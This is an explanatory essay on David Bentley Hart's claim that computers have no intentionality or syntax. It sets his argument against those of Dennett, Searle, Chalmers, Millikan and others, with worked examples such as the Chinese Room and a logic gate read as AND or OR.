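# David Bentley Hart's argument that computation cannot produce intentionality or meaning

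## What does David Bentley Hart claim about computers and meaning?

David Bentley Hart is an American philosopher and scholar of religion. He is Eastern Orthodox and an idealist, meaning he takes mind, not matter, to be the foundation of reality. Since 2013 he has argued in books and essays that computers do not think and never will, because nothing that happens inside a computer means anything. He opposes the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is a kind of computing, so that a machine running the right program would have thoughts as real as a person's.

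Hart (2017) wrote in *The Illusionist* that the physical functions of a computer contain "neither a semantics nor a syntax of meaning", meaning neither meanings nor any grammar for combining them. He made a stronger claim in *Reality Minus*, an essay that The New Atlantis put online in February 2022. He wrote that what appears on the screen is the result of a computation only for the person reading it, and that inside the machine such results "are not even computations".

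Hart denies that a pocket calculator adds numbers. This goes further than the common view that it adds them without knowing what a number is. When someone presses 2, +, 2 and =, currents run through circuits and a few bars on the display darken in the shape of a 4. In his view, nothing else happens in the calculator, and the number four and the adding belong to the people who designed it and the person using it.

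### The terms

In philosophy, *intentionality* means the directedness of thought, and it has little to do with intending to do something. A belief that the soup is too salty is about the soup, a wish for rain is about rain, and the word "Lisbon" is about a city, but a pebble isn't about anything. In *The Illusionist*, Hart uses the term for more than thoughts being about things. He also includes the mind's grasp of what it senses as having a definite meaning, its movement toward ends, and its power to act for reasons that no list of earlier physical causes would include. A chess program at least behaves as if it were moving toward an end, and someone could be impressed by that and still agree with Hart that the program's symbols refer to nothing.

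A map of Lisbon is also about Lisbon, but only because people drew it and can read it. This is *derived intentionality*, the aboutness that things have because minds make and use them. *Intrinsic intentionality* is aboutness that a thing has in itself, independent of anyone's interpretation, and Hart thinks that only living minds have it. He takes the word "derived" from John Searle, the American philosopher who made a closely related argument against thinking computers. In *The Pool of Narcissus*, an essay in the magazine Das Goetheanum, Hart's examples of derived intentionality are maps, signs, books, pictures, diagrams and plays.

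A thermometer is harder for Hart to explain than a map, because its liquid rises with the temperature whether or not anyone reads it. Some philosophers think reliable connections like this are the beginnings of meaning, but Hart disagrees. In *The Illusionist*, he allows that evolution could preserve a chance association between a behaviour and a feature of an animal's surroundings. But he insists that no series of small steps leads from there to a sign, because a sign depends on concepts and on a convention that somebody grasps. By that standard, the liquid only expands, and the meaning "21 degrees" comes from the people who mark and read the scale.

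*Syntax* is the form of symbols and the rules for combining them, and *semantics* is what the symbols mean or refer to. With enough patience, someone who knows no Hungarian could study a page of it, notice that certain endings recur, work out which words may follow which, and perhaps even write new sentences that a Hungarian would accept as well formed, all without knowing what the page is about. Hart thinks the common claim that a computer is in this reader's position, with syntax but no semantics, concedes too much. The reader at least takes the marks to be words, while nothing in a computer takes its voltages to be anything.

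The last term is *functionalism*, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, just as a thermometer is a thermometer whether it contains alcohol, mercury or a chip. Pain, on this view, is whatever state injury tends to cause and which in turn causes wincing and avoidance. If functionalism is right, the particular material isn't essential, and a mind that runs on neurons could in principle run on silicon (the technical name for this is "multiple realizability").

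Hart calls functionalism the dominant model of mind in the English-speaking world. As he describes it in *Reality Minus*, the brain starts as a device that turns stimuli into responses, then acquires a syntax, from which semantics follows almost automatically. On this account, people's mental states seem conscious and meaningful but are not. This is recognisably Daniel Dennett's version of functionalism, and Hart borrows Dennett's phrases "syntactic engine" and "semantic engine". The description fits functionalism in general less well, because one can define mental states by their roles without claiming that syntax comes first or that consciousness is an illusion.

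### The texts, 2013 to 2026

The idea already appears in *The Experience of God* (2013), though the passage that Mars Hill Audio reprints is mostly about devices other than computers. Hart criticizes writers who explain how the mind represents the world by comparing it to a camera or a television. He objects that "a camera does not look at pictures" and that a television does not watch itself. In his view, their workings represent something only because a conscious person means them to, so the comparison presupposes what it is supposed to explain. He says much the same about attempts to explain thought in terms of computers.

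*The Illusionist* (The New Atlantis, 2017) is Hart's review of Dennett's *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, which argues that minds arose from a vast number of small abilities, none of which involves any understanding. Hart replies that one might as well call the mind an abacus as a computer. He argues that programmers put meanings into physical traces and users get meanings back out of them, as happens with a book. He coins names for two errors he finds in Dennett. The "pleonastic fallacy" is trying to overcome a difference in kind by adding up differences of degree, and the "Narcissan fallacy" is mistaking the reflection of human thought in a device for a second mind.

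Hart also says that pointing out that computers only seem to think would normally be enough against someone who models the mind on a computer, but not against Dennett, who largely agrees about computers and believes the same is true of people. Hart therefore has to defend the reality of human consciousness separately, and he argues that an illusion of being conscious would need somebody conscious to experience it.

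Hart's 2021 book *Roland in Moonlight* consists largely of conversations with his dog, Roland, who makes a version of the argument. De Bruin (2025), in *Roland reflects on the implications of generative artificial intelligence on homo-digitalis*, quotes Roland on chess programs such as Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Roland says that even some of the programmers fell for the illusion of an intelligent opponent, when the only minds acting through the software were their own. Hart later argued in *The Pool of Narcissus* that nobody can win against computers at chess because computers do not play it.

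*Reality Minus* is a review of *Reality+* by David Chalmers, who thinks that conscious minds could exist in simulated worlds. In one argument, Chalmers asks the reader to imagine a brain whose cells are replaced, a few at a time over several weeks, by simulated cells that behave identically. The patient acts normally and reports being conscious at every stage, so it seems unlikely that consciousness has disappeared. Hart objects that this assumes from the outset that the brain is a sort of computer. He expects that a real patient would become deranged and then stop functioning altogether. This prediction about behaviour is separate from his claim that computation cannot produce meaning. If the patient kept talking sensibly to the end, Hart's prediction would be wrong, but it would still be debatable whether the new parts meant anything.

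Hart's 2022 essay newly denies that a computer contains any syntax at all. In 2017 he had denied that it contains a "syntax of meaning", which a generous reader might have taken to leave room for a purely formal syntax. In the essay he argues that syntax exists only in the activity of a mind, as an abstraction from a language that already means something, and that looking for it in the hardware is like mistaking a book's ink, paper and glue for its contents. Even the program as a unified whole is not in the machine, he says, because the machine contains only mechanical processes that "correspond" to the notation in which somebody wrote the code. A defender of computation may reply that such a correspondence between physical states and a program, if it is of the right sort, is all that anyone ever meant by a machine computing something.

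*The myth of machine consciousness makes Narcissus of us all* (Hart, 2023), a short essay published in the magazine Psyche in May 2023, starts from the journalist Kevin Roose's report that Bing's chatbot had declared its love for him. The essay condenses Hart's argument from the previous year and adds a warning. Hart thinks the technology is dangerous because it can never become conscious, and so has no conscience to appeal to. He points out that movable type changed the world even though books do not think.

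*The Pool of Narcissus*, a longer version of the same essay, adds that Charles Babbage's "analytical engine", a mechanical computer he designed in the nineteenth century, could in principle perform every function of a modern computer, though it might take untold centuries. Presumably the point is that few people would expect to find thoughts in its gearwheels. The essay also states that intrinsic intentionality is impossible without consciousness.

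Hart's most recent public statements do not extend the argument to newer AI systems. In a New York Times interview with Wehner (2026), *Jesus Is ‘a Light That’s Both Historical and Eternal’*, he spoke at length about mind without mentioning computers, but he did restate the larger view behind his claim about them. He said that seventeenth-century scientists arrived at a mechanical picture of nature by deliberately leaving out every mark of mind. This was a good method for studying bodies, he said, but their successors then tried to explain the mind with the same picture.

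### A dialogue among gods

Hart makes the case at greatest length in *All Things Are Full of Gods*, which Yale University Press published in August 2024. He first wrote it as an even longer treatise, according to the Seen & Unseen review *The provocateur philosopher who wants to wean us off the junk food*. The published book is a six-day conversation among four Greek gods in a garden. Day Four, "Machine and Soul", is about computation and takes up about sixty of the book's roughly five hundred pages. Hart returns to the subject in a coda called "The Age of the Machine".

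The book is a dialogue, and not all of its characters speak for Hart. According to *One to Zero*, Charles Carman's review in The New Atlantis, Psyche speaks for Hart on life and mind, Hermes on language, and Eros on what desire is ultimately for. Hephaistos, the blacksmith god, is the materialist. His lines don't state Hart's position, but Hart writes in the book that "Hephaistos is part of me" and that he speaks "for my doubts and hesitations".

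In the book's opening, which The Lamp printed as *The Irreducible*, Psyche has picked a rose after some deliberation. She concludes from this small act, among other things, that no machine has ever been or will ever be conscious or capable of thought. Hephaistos answers that living things are themselves machines made of smaller machines, and that a great many mindless parts add up to a mind. When Psyche says that no science could ever explain experience in physical terms, he warns her against predicting what future science will do. She replies that the obstacle is logical, so more data will not remove it. Readers can disagree about who wins these exchanges, and the reviewer for Christianity Today finished the book relating best to Hephaistos.

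The book also connects the claim about computers to a broader view of mind and life. A passage that De Bruin quotes describes mind and life as "one and the same irreducibility", with language as a further aspect of it. On this view, a computer doesn't mean anything for the same reason that it isn't alive.

### Three claims that Hart often makes together

Psyche's list mixes three separate claims, as do Hart's essays. The first is that computers are not conscious, meaning that they have no experiences. The second is that a computer's states are about something only because people give them meaning. The third is that minds are not computers, so human thinking is not computation.

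A person can accept some of these claims without accepting the others. Someone might be sure that a household robot feels nothing and still think that its stored floor plan is about the living room, whether or not anyone looks at it. Someone else might deny that the brain is a computer but have no settled opinion on whether a computer could mean something in its own way.

Hart's claim about meaning is the distinctive one, and it depends on the other two in different ways. If intrinsic intentionality requires consciousness, as he says in *The Pool of Narcissus*, then a computer that is not conscious cannot mean anything, and his arguments about syntax, ink and abacuses are unnecessary. But Hart only asserts the requirement there and defers the argument for it. A reader who doesn't accept it has to judge the claim about meaning by what he says about symbols.

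The claim about meaning supports the claim about minds. If computing never produces meaning, and people do mean things, then human thought is not just computing. Dennett rejects the second premise, at least if "meaning things" is more than a useful way of describing a complicated machine. In *Reality Minus*, Hart gives many other reasons for denying that minds are computers, including the unity of experience, the mind's openness to ideas that no rule prepared it for, and its desire for truth as such. These reasons concern people and don't show whether a symbol in a machine could refer to something.

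Hart says in the same essay that machines are composites of inert parts that thinking beings have organised from outside to perform some function. If that is what "machine" means, it is unsurprising that machines don't think. A functionalist could agree and ask whether a computer running a program is only a machine in that sense.

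## Why does Hart think meaning cannot be built up from symbols?

Hart is arguing against Daniel Dennett's account of how a brain could come to handle meanings without anybody putting them there.

A brain is a physical organ, so its neurons can respond only to a signal's physical features, such as its strength and timing, and not to the fact that it means "lion". In Dennett's terms, the brain is a *syntactic engine*, a device driven by the form of its signals, but an animal seems to need a *semantic engine*, a device driven by their meaning. In *overview of my work in philosophy*, which a blog reposted in 2010, Dennett concludes that a brain can only mimic a semantic engine. Evolution keeps the brains whose mechanical responses happen to fit what matters to the animal, so from outside they look as if they respond to meaning.

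Dennett calls this kind of ability "competence without comprehension". In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, Dennett (2009) takes his model from Alan Turing. Before there were computing machines, "computers" were people, many of them women with mathematics degrees, who did long calculations by hand. Turing realised that they didn't need to know what arithmetic was, because each step depended only on the symbol in front of them and the state they were in. Similarly, a cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, without needing to know why this works. Dennett told Big Think that comprehension is an effect of many such competences, not their source.

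On this account, human minds also need culture. Dennett borrows Richard Dawkins's word *meme* for an item of culture, such as a word or a technique, that spreads by copying. People copy words especially well because a language has a small stock of distinct sounds and listeners correct for accents and mumbling. People can therefore pass on a recipe accurately while only half understanding it.

Hart thinks it is backwards to put mechanism first, then syntax, then meaning, and a conscious mind (or the appearance of one) last.

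### The argument step by step

Hart doesn't number his premises, but his essays support this reconstruction:

1. A sign means something only under an interpretation. In *The Illusionist*, Hart writes that "all semantic information consists in the interpretation of signs", and he adds that signs depend on concepts "all the way down".
2. Syntax is an abstraction from a working language and cannot exist before one. In *Reality Minus*, Hart calls syntax on its own an "artificial distillate" of a complete language.
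3. Syntax and semantics exist only in the activity of a mind. Hart places both of them in a "hermeneutical rather than physical space", meaning a space of interpretation. In *The Pool of Narcissus*, he specifies a living mind.
4. A machine holds only physical states that correspond to a notation, as a book holds ink and paper.
5. So anyone who derives mind from meaning, meaning from syntax and syntax from mechanism is deriving a cause from its own effects. As Hart puts it in *Reality Minus*, "Mind cannot arise from its own contingent consequences."

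A knitting pattern illustrates Hart's argument. "K2, p2" means "knit two, purl two" only because knitters agreed on it, and the rules for combining such abbreviations make sense only because the abbreviations already stand for stitches. If someone punches the pattern into a card for a knitting machine, the card contains only holes. Explaining knitters as the product of punched cards would be backwards, because knitters made the cards. Hart thinks the computational theory of mind makes the same mistake when it explains thought as the product of computation.

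### Grammar, ink and paper

Hart's main evidence that syntax can't come before a complete language is that nobody has found a primitive or half-formed human language. This evidence is weak, since all living people share the same capacity for language and earlier stages would have left no fossils. Hart anticipates this objection, and in *The Illusionist* he makes the stronger claim that a forerunner of language is logically impossible.

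Hart's main example is Merge, which the linguists Noam Chomsky and Robert Berwick propose as the most basic operation of grammar. Merge joins two elements, such as a noun and a verb, into a unit, and sounds simple enough for a single mutation to have produced it. It works on grammatical closeness rather than how near words are in the sentence. In "the dogs near the cat are asleep", "are" belongs with "dogs", though "cat" is nearer. Hart argues in *The Pool of Narcissus* that Merge is simple only inside a language that already sorts its words into nouns, verbs and the rest, so it can't be what language was built from.

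This may well be a problem for Chomsky and Berwick, because it shows that one proposed precursor of language already depends on full language. Hart says that every other attempt to construct a precursor has secretly relied on full language too, but repeated failure doesn't prove that the task is impossible. Syntax in the computer scientist's sense is also looser than grammar. A logician can write down rules for rearranging marks and decide only afterwards what the marks stand for, if anything. Although she has a mind and a language, she didn't derive those rules from signs that already had a meaning.

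The comparison between a program and a book is more persuasive at first. A copy of *Moby-Dick* is made of ink, paper and glue, and a chemical analysis of them wouldn't show that the book is about a whale. That meaning depends on Melville and his readers, and Hart thinks the meaning of a program depends on its writers and users in the same way.

But a hole in a knitting machine's card moves a needle, whereas the ink on page 40 of a book doesn't bring about page 41. The sweater comes out with the right pattern even if nobody in the factory can read the card. Hart would call this mere mechanism, which he and John Searle both hold counts as computing only for an observer.

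Even if that is right, the book comparison applies to brains as well as computers. A surgeon who opens a skull finds only physical processes, and if that shows that a thing contains no meaning, then brains contain none. Hart more or less accepts this. He says in *Reality Minus* that brains aren't syntactic or semantic engines any more than computers are, and as an idealist he doesn't expect matter to produce thought. He also suggests there that the brain's living tissue and its history of growth have something to do with its capacity for thought, but he doesn't explain how tissue could help with meaning where silicon couldn't. Readers who believe that brains produce thoughts have reason to be wary of the comparison, since it counts equally against their own thoughts.

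### Memes and small steps

Hart objects that memes, such as words and customs, are supposed to produce intentionality but already consist of it. He argues that they exist only as meanings that people grasp. In *The Pool of Narcissus* he calls them "little fragments of intentionality" that would somehow have to exist before intentionality did. He also denies that words spread like viruses, because people adopt and use them on purpose.

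Hart is right that aboutness can't have begun with memes, but I don't think Dennett needs it to. In Dennett's 2009 paper, memes arrive late, among animals that already have something like beliefs, and multiply their existing abilities. Dennett also notes that people can relay information they don't understand, as generations of churchgoers did with Latin prayers. Hart could answer that somebody understood the Latin, and that the others at least meant to repeat it. The spread of memes shows how people can pass on meaning without understanding it, but it doesn't explain how meaning began.

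Hart directs his charge of pleonastic fallacy at that origin because he thinks a sign differs in kind from any chance association. Dennett replies that living cells are full of protein machines that copy, proofread and carry things, none of them alive or comprehending. He asks why comprehension should be "the lone exception" if every other ability that life requires can be put together from such parts. He adds that as machines become more competent, the claim that they have no comprehension sounds less and less convincing.

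Gradual explanations are often good ones. Latin became Italian, though no generation of parents spoke a different language from their children. Adding up small steps is a fallacy only if the difference is absolute. Hart and Dennett disagree about whether this difference is absolute, so calling the reasoning a fallacy doesn't settle the matter. But "many small steps" isn't an explanation until Dennett says what changes along the way to make a state that was about nothing become about something.

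In *The Illusionist*, Hart grants that it is "perhaps" possible to think of intentional consciousness as having arisen from purely physical ingredients, though nobody can yet imagine how. This concession is inconsistent with his argument that mind can't arise from mechanism.

### Where do people get their meanings?

Hart treats human minds as lenders of meaning who never had to borrow any. Dennett thinks there are no such lenders.

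Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, recalls umpiring a baseball game. On a close play at first base, he jerked his thumb up, the signal for "out", while yelling "Safe!" The players asked which he had meant, and he couldn't tell them. Even a record of his intention in his brain would be one more text that someone had to interpret. Dennett concludes that no deeper fact settles what a person means when the best interpretations disagree. He describes people as artifacts that natural selection designed to carry genes into the future. The paper *natural teleology and logic* summarises his view as saying that human intentionality is derived, like a machine's, but with "Mother Nature" as the designer.

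If thoughts are signs, Hart's premise that signs need interpretation leads to an infinite regress, because each thought needs another to interpret it. Hart can stop the regress by saying that thoughts are intrinsically about things and need no interpreter. But then his premise covers only public signs, such as words and maps, and doesn't explain what makes a thought about anything.

Dennett's position has its own problems. One confusing case at first base hardly shows that there is no fact about what people mean the rest of the time, and Dennett himself says that asking Jones about his shopping list almost always works. Interpreting is also something minds do, so if thoughts get their meaning from interpretation, Hart can fairly ask who did the interpreting before there were minds. Dennett answers that natural selection "recognizes" a good design only in the sense that the bad ones disappear.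 That answer helps only if someone can explain how selection could produce meaning without an interpreter.

A functionalist will deny that syntax and semantics exist only in a mind's activity, so Hart needs an argument for this premise. *Reality Minus* gives a partly historical one, that minds find patterns in their own operations and use them to make instruments such as books, abacuses and computers. This is a fair account of where computers came from, but it doesn't show that meaning always needs a prior mind. Similarly, the fact that matches are made in factories doesn't show that fire needs a factory, since lightning also starts fires. Hart also appeals to the mind's open-ended desire for truth, but this concerns human thought and leaves open whether something much simpler could mean something.

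David Brown's *Book review* (2025) in the Church Times complains that *All Things Are Full of Gods* dismisses Hephaistos too readily, although his role in the dialogue is to demand a fuller defence of Hart's view. The other gods call him "Phaesty", his physicalist arguments repeatedly meet with insults, and he even accepts his lameness as a symbol of their weakness. Brown, a theologian, agrees with Hart that nobody can translate the intentional character of language into physical terms, but he thinks Hart moves too quickly to his own conclusions, which seem to him just as insecure. The essays have a similar gap, because even if Dennett fails to explain meaning, that wouldn't show that only a mind could be its source.

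### The frog and the pellet

The philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan each tried to explain aboutness without starting from a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, revised 2022) describes both theories.

Dretske starts from *indication*. One state indicates another if, under certain background conditions, the first never occurs without the second. Indication can't be the same as meaning, because it can't be mistaken. Suppose Joan has a brain state that cats usually cause, and one evening a small fox causes it. If the state means whatever causes it, it meant "cat or small fox" all along, and Joan made no error. Dretske's solution is that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A thing can fail to perform its function. A damaged pineal gland may secrete no melatonin, but that is still its function, because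 selection favoured such glands for secreting it. In the same way, a state that has the function of indicating cats can occur when there is no cat.

Millikan focuses more on whatever uses the state. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and the beavers nearby dive. Diving helped their ancestors survive only when there was danger, so a slap means "danger here, now" and is a false alarm if there is no danger.

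When something small, dark and moving passes a frog, the frog's visual system produces a signal and its tongue shoots out. This has kept frogs alive because such things were often flies. On Millikan's theory, the signal means roughly "frog food here, now", because the tongue fed the frog's ancestors only when the signal coincided with food. If a lead pellet goes past, the same signal occurs and the frog snaps at it, but there is no food, so the signal is false. It can be false without the frog grasping a convention or a biologist watching.

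The theory has difficulty settling what a signal is about. Karen Neander, who developed a different version, held that the frog's signal can't be about food because its eyes can't respond to nutritional value. If the signal means only "something small, dark and moving", then it is true of the pellet, and the frog has made no mistake. Dretske ran into a similar difficulty with ocean bacteria whose tiny internal magnets steer them down into mud without oxygen. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them upward to their deaths, and selection doesn't obviously determine whether the signal was wrong about oxygen or right about the local magnetic field.

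Another problem is Swampman, an imaginary exact copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson that forms by chance. He would talk with Davidson's friends just as Davidson would, but standard versions of the theory imply that he has no thoughts about anything, because his brain has no history of selection. Many people find that hard to believe.

Hart would reply that the frog has only a useful association, which isn't a sign. He writes in *The Illusionist* that signs are separable from what they refer to and can be combined in new ways. Millikan and Dretske could agree that frogs have no signs by that definition, because they are trying to explain something more basic, a state that is about something and can be wrong about it. Some animal signals also vary systematically. The length and direction of a honeybee's waggle dance, for example, correspond to the distance and direction of nectar. But the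 dance is still far from language, since a bee can't use it to ask a question or tell a story.

Hart's answer doesn't explain the frog's mistake. He could say that the mistake exists only in the biologist's interpretation, and that the frog simply had bad luck. Or he could say that the frog means something because it is alive and aware, since he writes in *The Pool of Narcissus* that awareness probably always includes some intentionality. That would suit his view that mind and life are inseparable. But being alive doesn't explain why the signal is about food rather than passing shadows. One explanation, though disputed, is the signal's function.

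Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply theories of this kind to language models. They cite experiments in which GPT-3, after seeing a few examples, placed new colour words fairly accurately in a standard colour space. They don't think such a match amounts to meaning, because it is easy to find some mapping between almost any two structures. They argue that text does connect a model to the world, just as people who have never been near enriched uranium can talk about it because of what others have said and written. But predicting the next word concerns only text, so the model also needs a function that involves the world. They find one in training with human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers, partly for truthfulness, and the model is adjusted accordingly. They argue that this gives the model the function of stating facts, so a false answer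 is a misrepresentation, like the frog's signal. Hart could object that the people doing the ranking supply the standard. Coelho Mollo and Millière would answer that the ranking is how the model's states came to have meaning, and that they now have it whether or not anyone interprets them. A more serious objection is that people reward what they believe, so the model's function may only be to produce answers they approve of. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models understand anything, which led *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) to ask what their kind of grounding achieves. If their argument works, a computer's states could be about the world even though the computer understood nothing, which Hart says is impossible.

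## How does Hart's argument differ from John Searle's?

John Searle (1932–2025), who taught philosophy at Berkeley, was as sure as Hart that running a program doesn't make a computer understand anything. But he was a naturalist who thought brains produce minds much as leaves produce sugar, and his best-known argument leaves open whether some other kind of machine could think.

### The Chinese Room

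In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale had a program that answered questions about short restaurant stories. If a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, the program could answer that he didn't eat it, though the story never mentions this. Some researchers concluded that the computer understood the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines doing the program's job himself. He is alone in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English that tells him which shapes to hand back when certain other shapes come in. The people outside call the shapes they send in "questions" and the shapes he hands back "answers", and the rules are so good that his answers could pass for a native speaker's. Yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese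 either.

Searle concludes that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument* gives his 1984 version of the argument: programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form alone is not sufficient for content, so a program alone is not sufficient for a mind. The Chinese room thought experiment supports the premise about form and content.

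In the 1980 paper, Searle also says that any intentionality a computer seems to have exists "solely in the minds" of its programmers and users, and Hart has written almost the same sentence. The Chinese room fits Hart's argument less well, because the man inside has syntax without semantics, and Hart thinks syntax can't exist apart from semantics. Hart could say that the man can follow the rules only because he has a mind and can read English. But then the story shows what a person can do with marks he doesn't understand, rather than what a computer can do, since a computer has nobody inside to read the rules.

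### The whole room, and a robot

According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and go outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The philosopher David Cole argues that any understanding in the Chinese room would belong to a new mind that the running program creates, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence against it. Suppose somebody asks the room, in Chinese, how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers won't give Searle's height or breakfast. If the program also takes questions in Korean, the Korean answers might show quite different memories, and the Chinese and Korean speakers might each deny knowing the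 other's language. Cole's argument shows that Searle hasn't ruled out such a mind, but not that one exists.

Hart would probably compare Cole's Chinese speaker to a character in a play, whose breakfast the playwright made up. He answers the systems reply more directly in *Reality Minus*, where he says that systems as such have no "unified and simultaneous view of anything", because the parts of a mechanism have to stay separate to work. If he is right, the room isn't conscious. It could still have a state about hamburgers unless aboutness requires consciousness, and Hart hasn't argued that it does.

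The *robot reply* is that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but a computer with a body could. With a camera and arms, a robot could see hamburgers and pick them up, which would connect its word for them to the real thing. Searle points out that anyone who makes this reply has already conceded that handling symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and learns nothing about hamburgers.

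The robot reply is a bigger problem for Hart than for Searle. Searle only has to show that a program by itself isn't enough for understanding, and he allows that a machine with the right physical powers could understand Chinese. Hart says that nothing in any computer is about anything, so he also has to show that the robot's connections to the world don't give its states meaning. On theories like Dretske's and Millikan's, those connections could make one of the robot's states mean "hamburger", whatever the man inside knows. Hart would call this a mere association, but then he has to explain what has gone wrong when the robot picks up a plastic hamburger.

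### Searle's second argument

In 1980 Searle took it for granted that computers at least have syntax, but he later called this a mistake. Searle (1990) argues in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. A carburettor can be brass or steel, but it has to have certain physical effects, so nobody proposes to make one out of pigeons. Yet people who write about computation do say that pigeons trained to peck in the right way could be a computer. Searle takes this to show that being a computer isn't a physical property. It is more like being a chair, since a rock of the right shape is a chair only for someone who uses it as one.

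Searle says that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the structure of the program. If so, the claim that the brain is a digital computer has no clear sense, and so isn't even false. Unlike a laptop, a brain has no user who interprets what it does.

This is very close to Hart's claim that what happens in the machine is "not even computations". But Searle argues from physics, where no property makes one thing a 1 and another a 0, while Hart argues from language, where he thinks syntax exists only as part of a system of signs that already means something. Searle's version is easier to test, because one can take a circuit and ask what it computes.

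### One gate, two readings

A logic gate is a small circuit that turns input voltages into an output voltage. Suppose one has two inputs, and its output is high only when both inputs are high. The last two columns of this table show the voltages as digits, first with high as 1 and then with high as 0.

| Input A | Input B | Output | High = 1 (AND) | High = 0 (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
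| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

AND gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, and OR gives 1 when at least one of them is. The same circuit can compute either, depending on which voltage someone reads as 1, and no measurement would reveal which reading is correct. Searle notes that the philosopher Ned Block, whose textbook example uses 4 and 7 volts, calls the assignment of digits to voltages conventional.

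Searle and Hart are right that the voltages don't determine whether this is an AND gate or an OR gate. But they do limit which functions the gate can be labelled as computing, and that limit exists before anyone labels it. Even choosing the labels separately for each wire gives only eight of the sixteen possible functions of two binary digits. In all eight, one row of the table has a different output from the other three, because relabelling can't get rid of the odd row. "Exclusive or", which gives 1 when the inputs differ, has two rows with each output, so no labelling turns this gate into an exclusive-or gate.

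Some larger circuits compute the same function even if we swap 1 and 0 throughout. A full adder takes three binary digits and gives their sum as a two-digit binary number. If the inputs are high, high and low, the outputs are high and low. Reading high as 1 gives 1 + 1 + 0 = 10, which is binary for two. Reading high as 0 gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 01. Both sums are correct, as they are for every other set of inputs. Hart therefore needs more than the gate example to show that a calculator doesn't add. But the adder doesn't refute his whole view, because nothing in it determines whether it is adding sheep or euros.

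### Can a wall run a word processor?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had made a claim much like Searle's, that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, which is a machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. For example, a rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, so one can call its condition at noon A, its condition a second later B, the next one A, and so on. By Putnam's standard, the rock then implements an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B.

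In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) argues against Putnam that a system implements a computation only if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure, including steps that are never taken. A program specifies what would follow from every state and input, while the labels on the rock record only what did follow. If someone running WordStar types K instead of J, a different letter appears, but nothing about Searle's wall corresponds to typing K. Chalmers's *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* argues that there are objective conditions for implementing a computation and that Searle's pessimism is unjustified.

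Searle anticipated this objection. He conceded that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but he thought this wouldn't help, because syntax would still depend on an observer. The concession weakens his argument more than he admits. If a machine needs a definite causal organisation to run WordStar, then whether it has that organisation is as objective as whether a heart pumps blood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Georges Rey adds that physics may not define what a logical 1 is, but it doesn't follow that 1s depend on observers. Kidneys, for example, aren't defined by physics, but they don't depend on observers.

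Chalmers can say that the gate implements both AND and OR. The philosopher Oron Shagrir thinks cases like this are a problem for the view that implementing the right computation is enough to have a mind, because one system might implement two such computations at once and so have two minds. This is a good objection to functionalism, but it gives no reason to deny that computers compute.

In his 2015 book *Physical Computation*, Gualtiero Piccinini gives an account in which computing doesn't require representing anything. He defines a computer as a mechanism whose function is to process its inputs by a rule that depends only on certain differences between them, such as high and low voltage, so the same rule could work in silicon or in pigeons. A wall has no such function, so it isn't running WordStar. Hart might object that a calculator has its function only because it serves people's purposes,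 and Piccinini would agree that artifacts get their functions roughly that way. But a device can perform a function people gave it even when no one is there, as a smoke alarm does when it detects smoke in an empty house.

If Chalmers or Piccinini is right, Hart has to give up his claim of "not even computations". He could still say that nothing in the machine means anything, and Piccinini's account suits him there, since it allows computation without meaning. But he can't use the absence of syntax to prove the absence of meaning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Searle's critics can agree that nothing inside a computer reads symbols or recognises their form. They think any meaning a computer's states have comes from their causal connections, so the absence of syntax wouldn't matter.

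### Brains, machines and organisms

Searle's answer to whether a machine could think is "obviously, yes", because people are such machines. He regards intentionality as a biological phenomenon like lactation, and he thinks we could find out only by investigation whether Martians with a different chemistry might have it too. He sees no reason to expect a computer simulation of thought to produce thought, since a simulation of lactation produces no milk. He accuses people who believe that programs can think of being dualists without realising it, because a mind that could run on anything would have no special connection with the brain. In *Reality Minus*, Hart sympathises with this complaint and calls Searle "a convinced philosophical naturalist if ever there was one".

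Hart can't accept Searle's alternative, that brains produce minds. In *Mind, Soul, World*, his notes for a colloquium at Notre Dame, Hart (2016) describes his conclusion as "theistic idealism" and proposes to look for the place of nature within mind, where others look for the place of mind within nature. He also says that the properties of a whole must be reducible to those of its ingredients, because otherwise "emergence" is just a word for magic. On that principle, mindless matter couldn't produce a mind in a brain any more than in a computer. Hart has a point, because Searle never explained how brains produce minds. But Hart's own solution is a claim about all of reality, and Searle's case against thinking programs doesn't need such a claim.

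It also raises a problem that Searle doesn't have. The title of *All Things Are Full of Gods* is a saying of the Greek philosopher Thales, who, according to Aristotle, also thought that magnets have souls because they move iron. Hart admires the ancient and medieval view that reason dwells in all matter and directs it towards mind. Silicon is matter too, so Hart needs to explain why this view wouldn't extend to computers.

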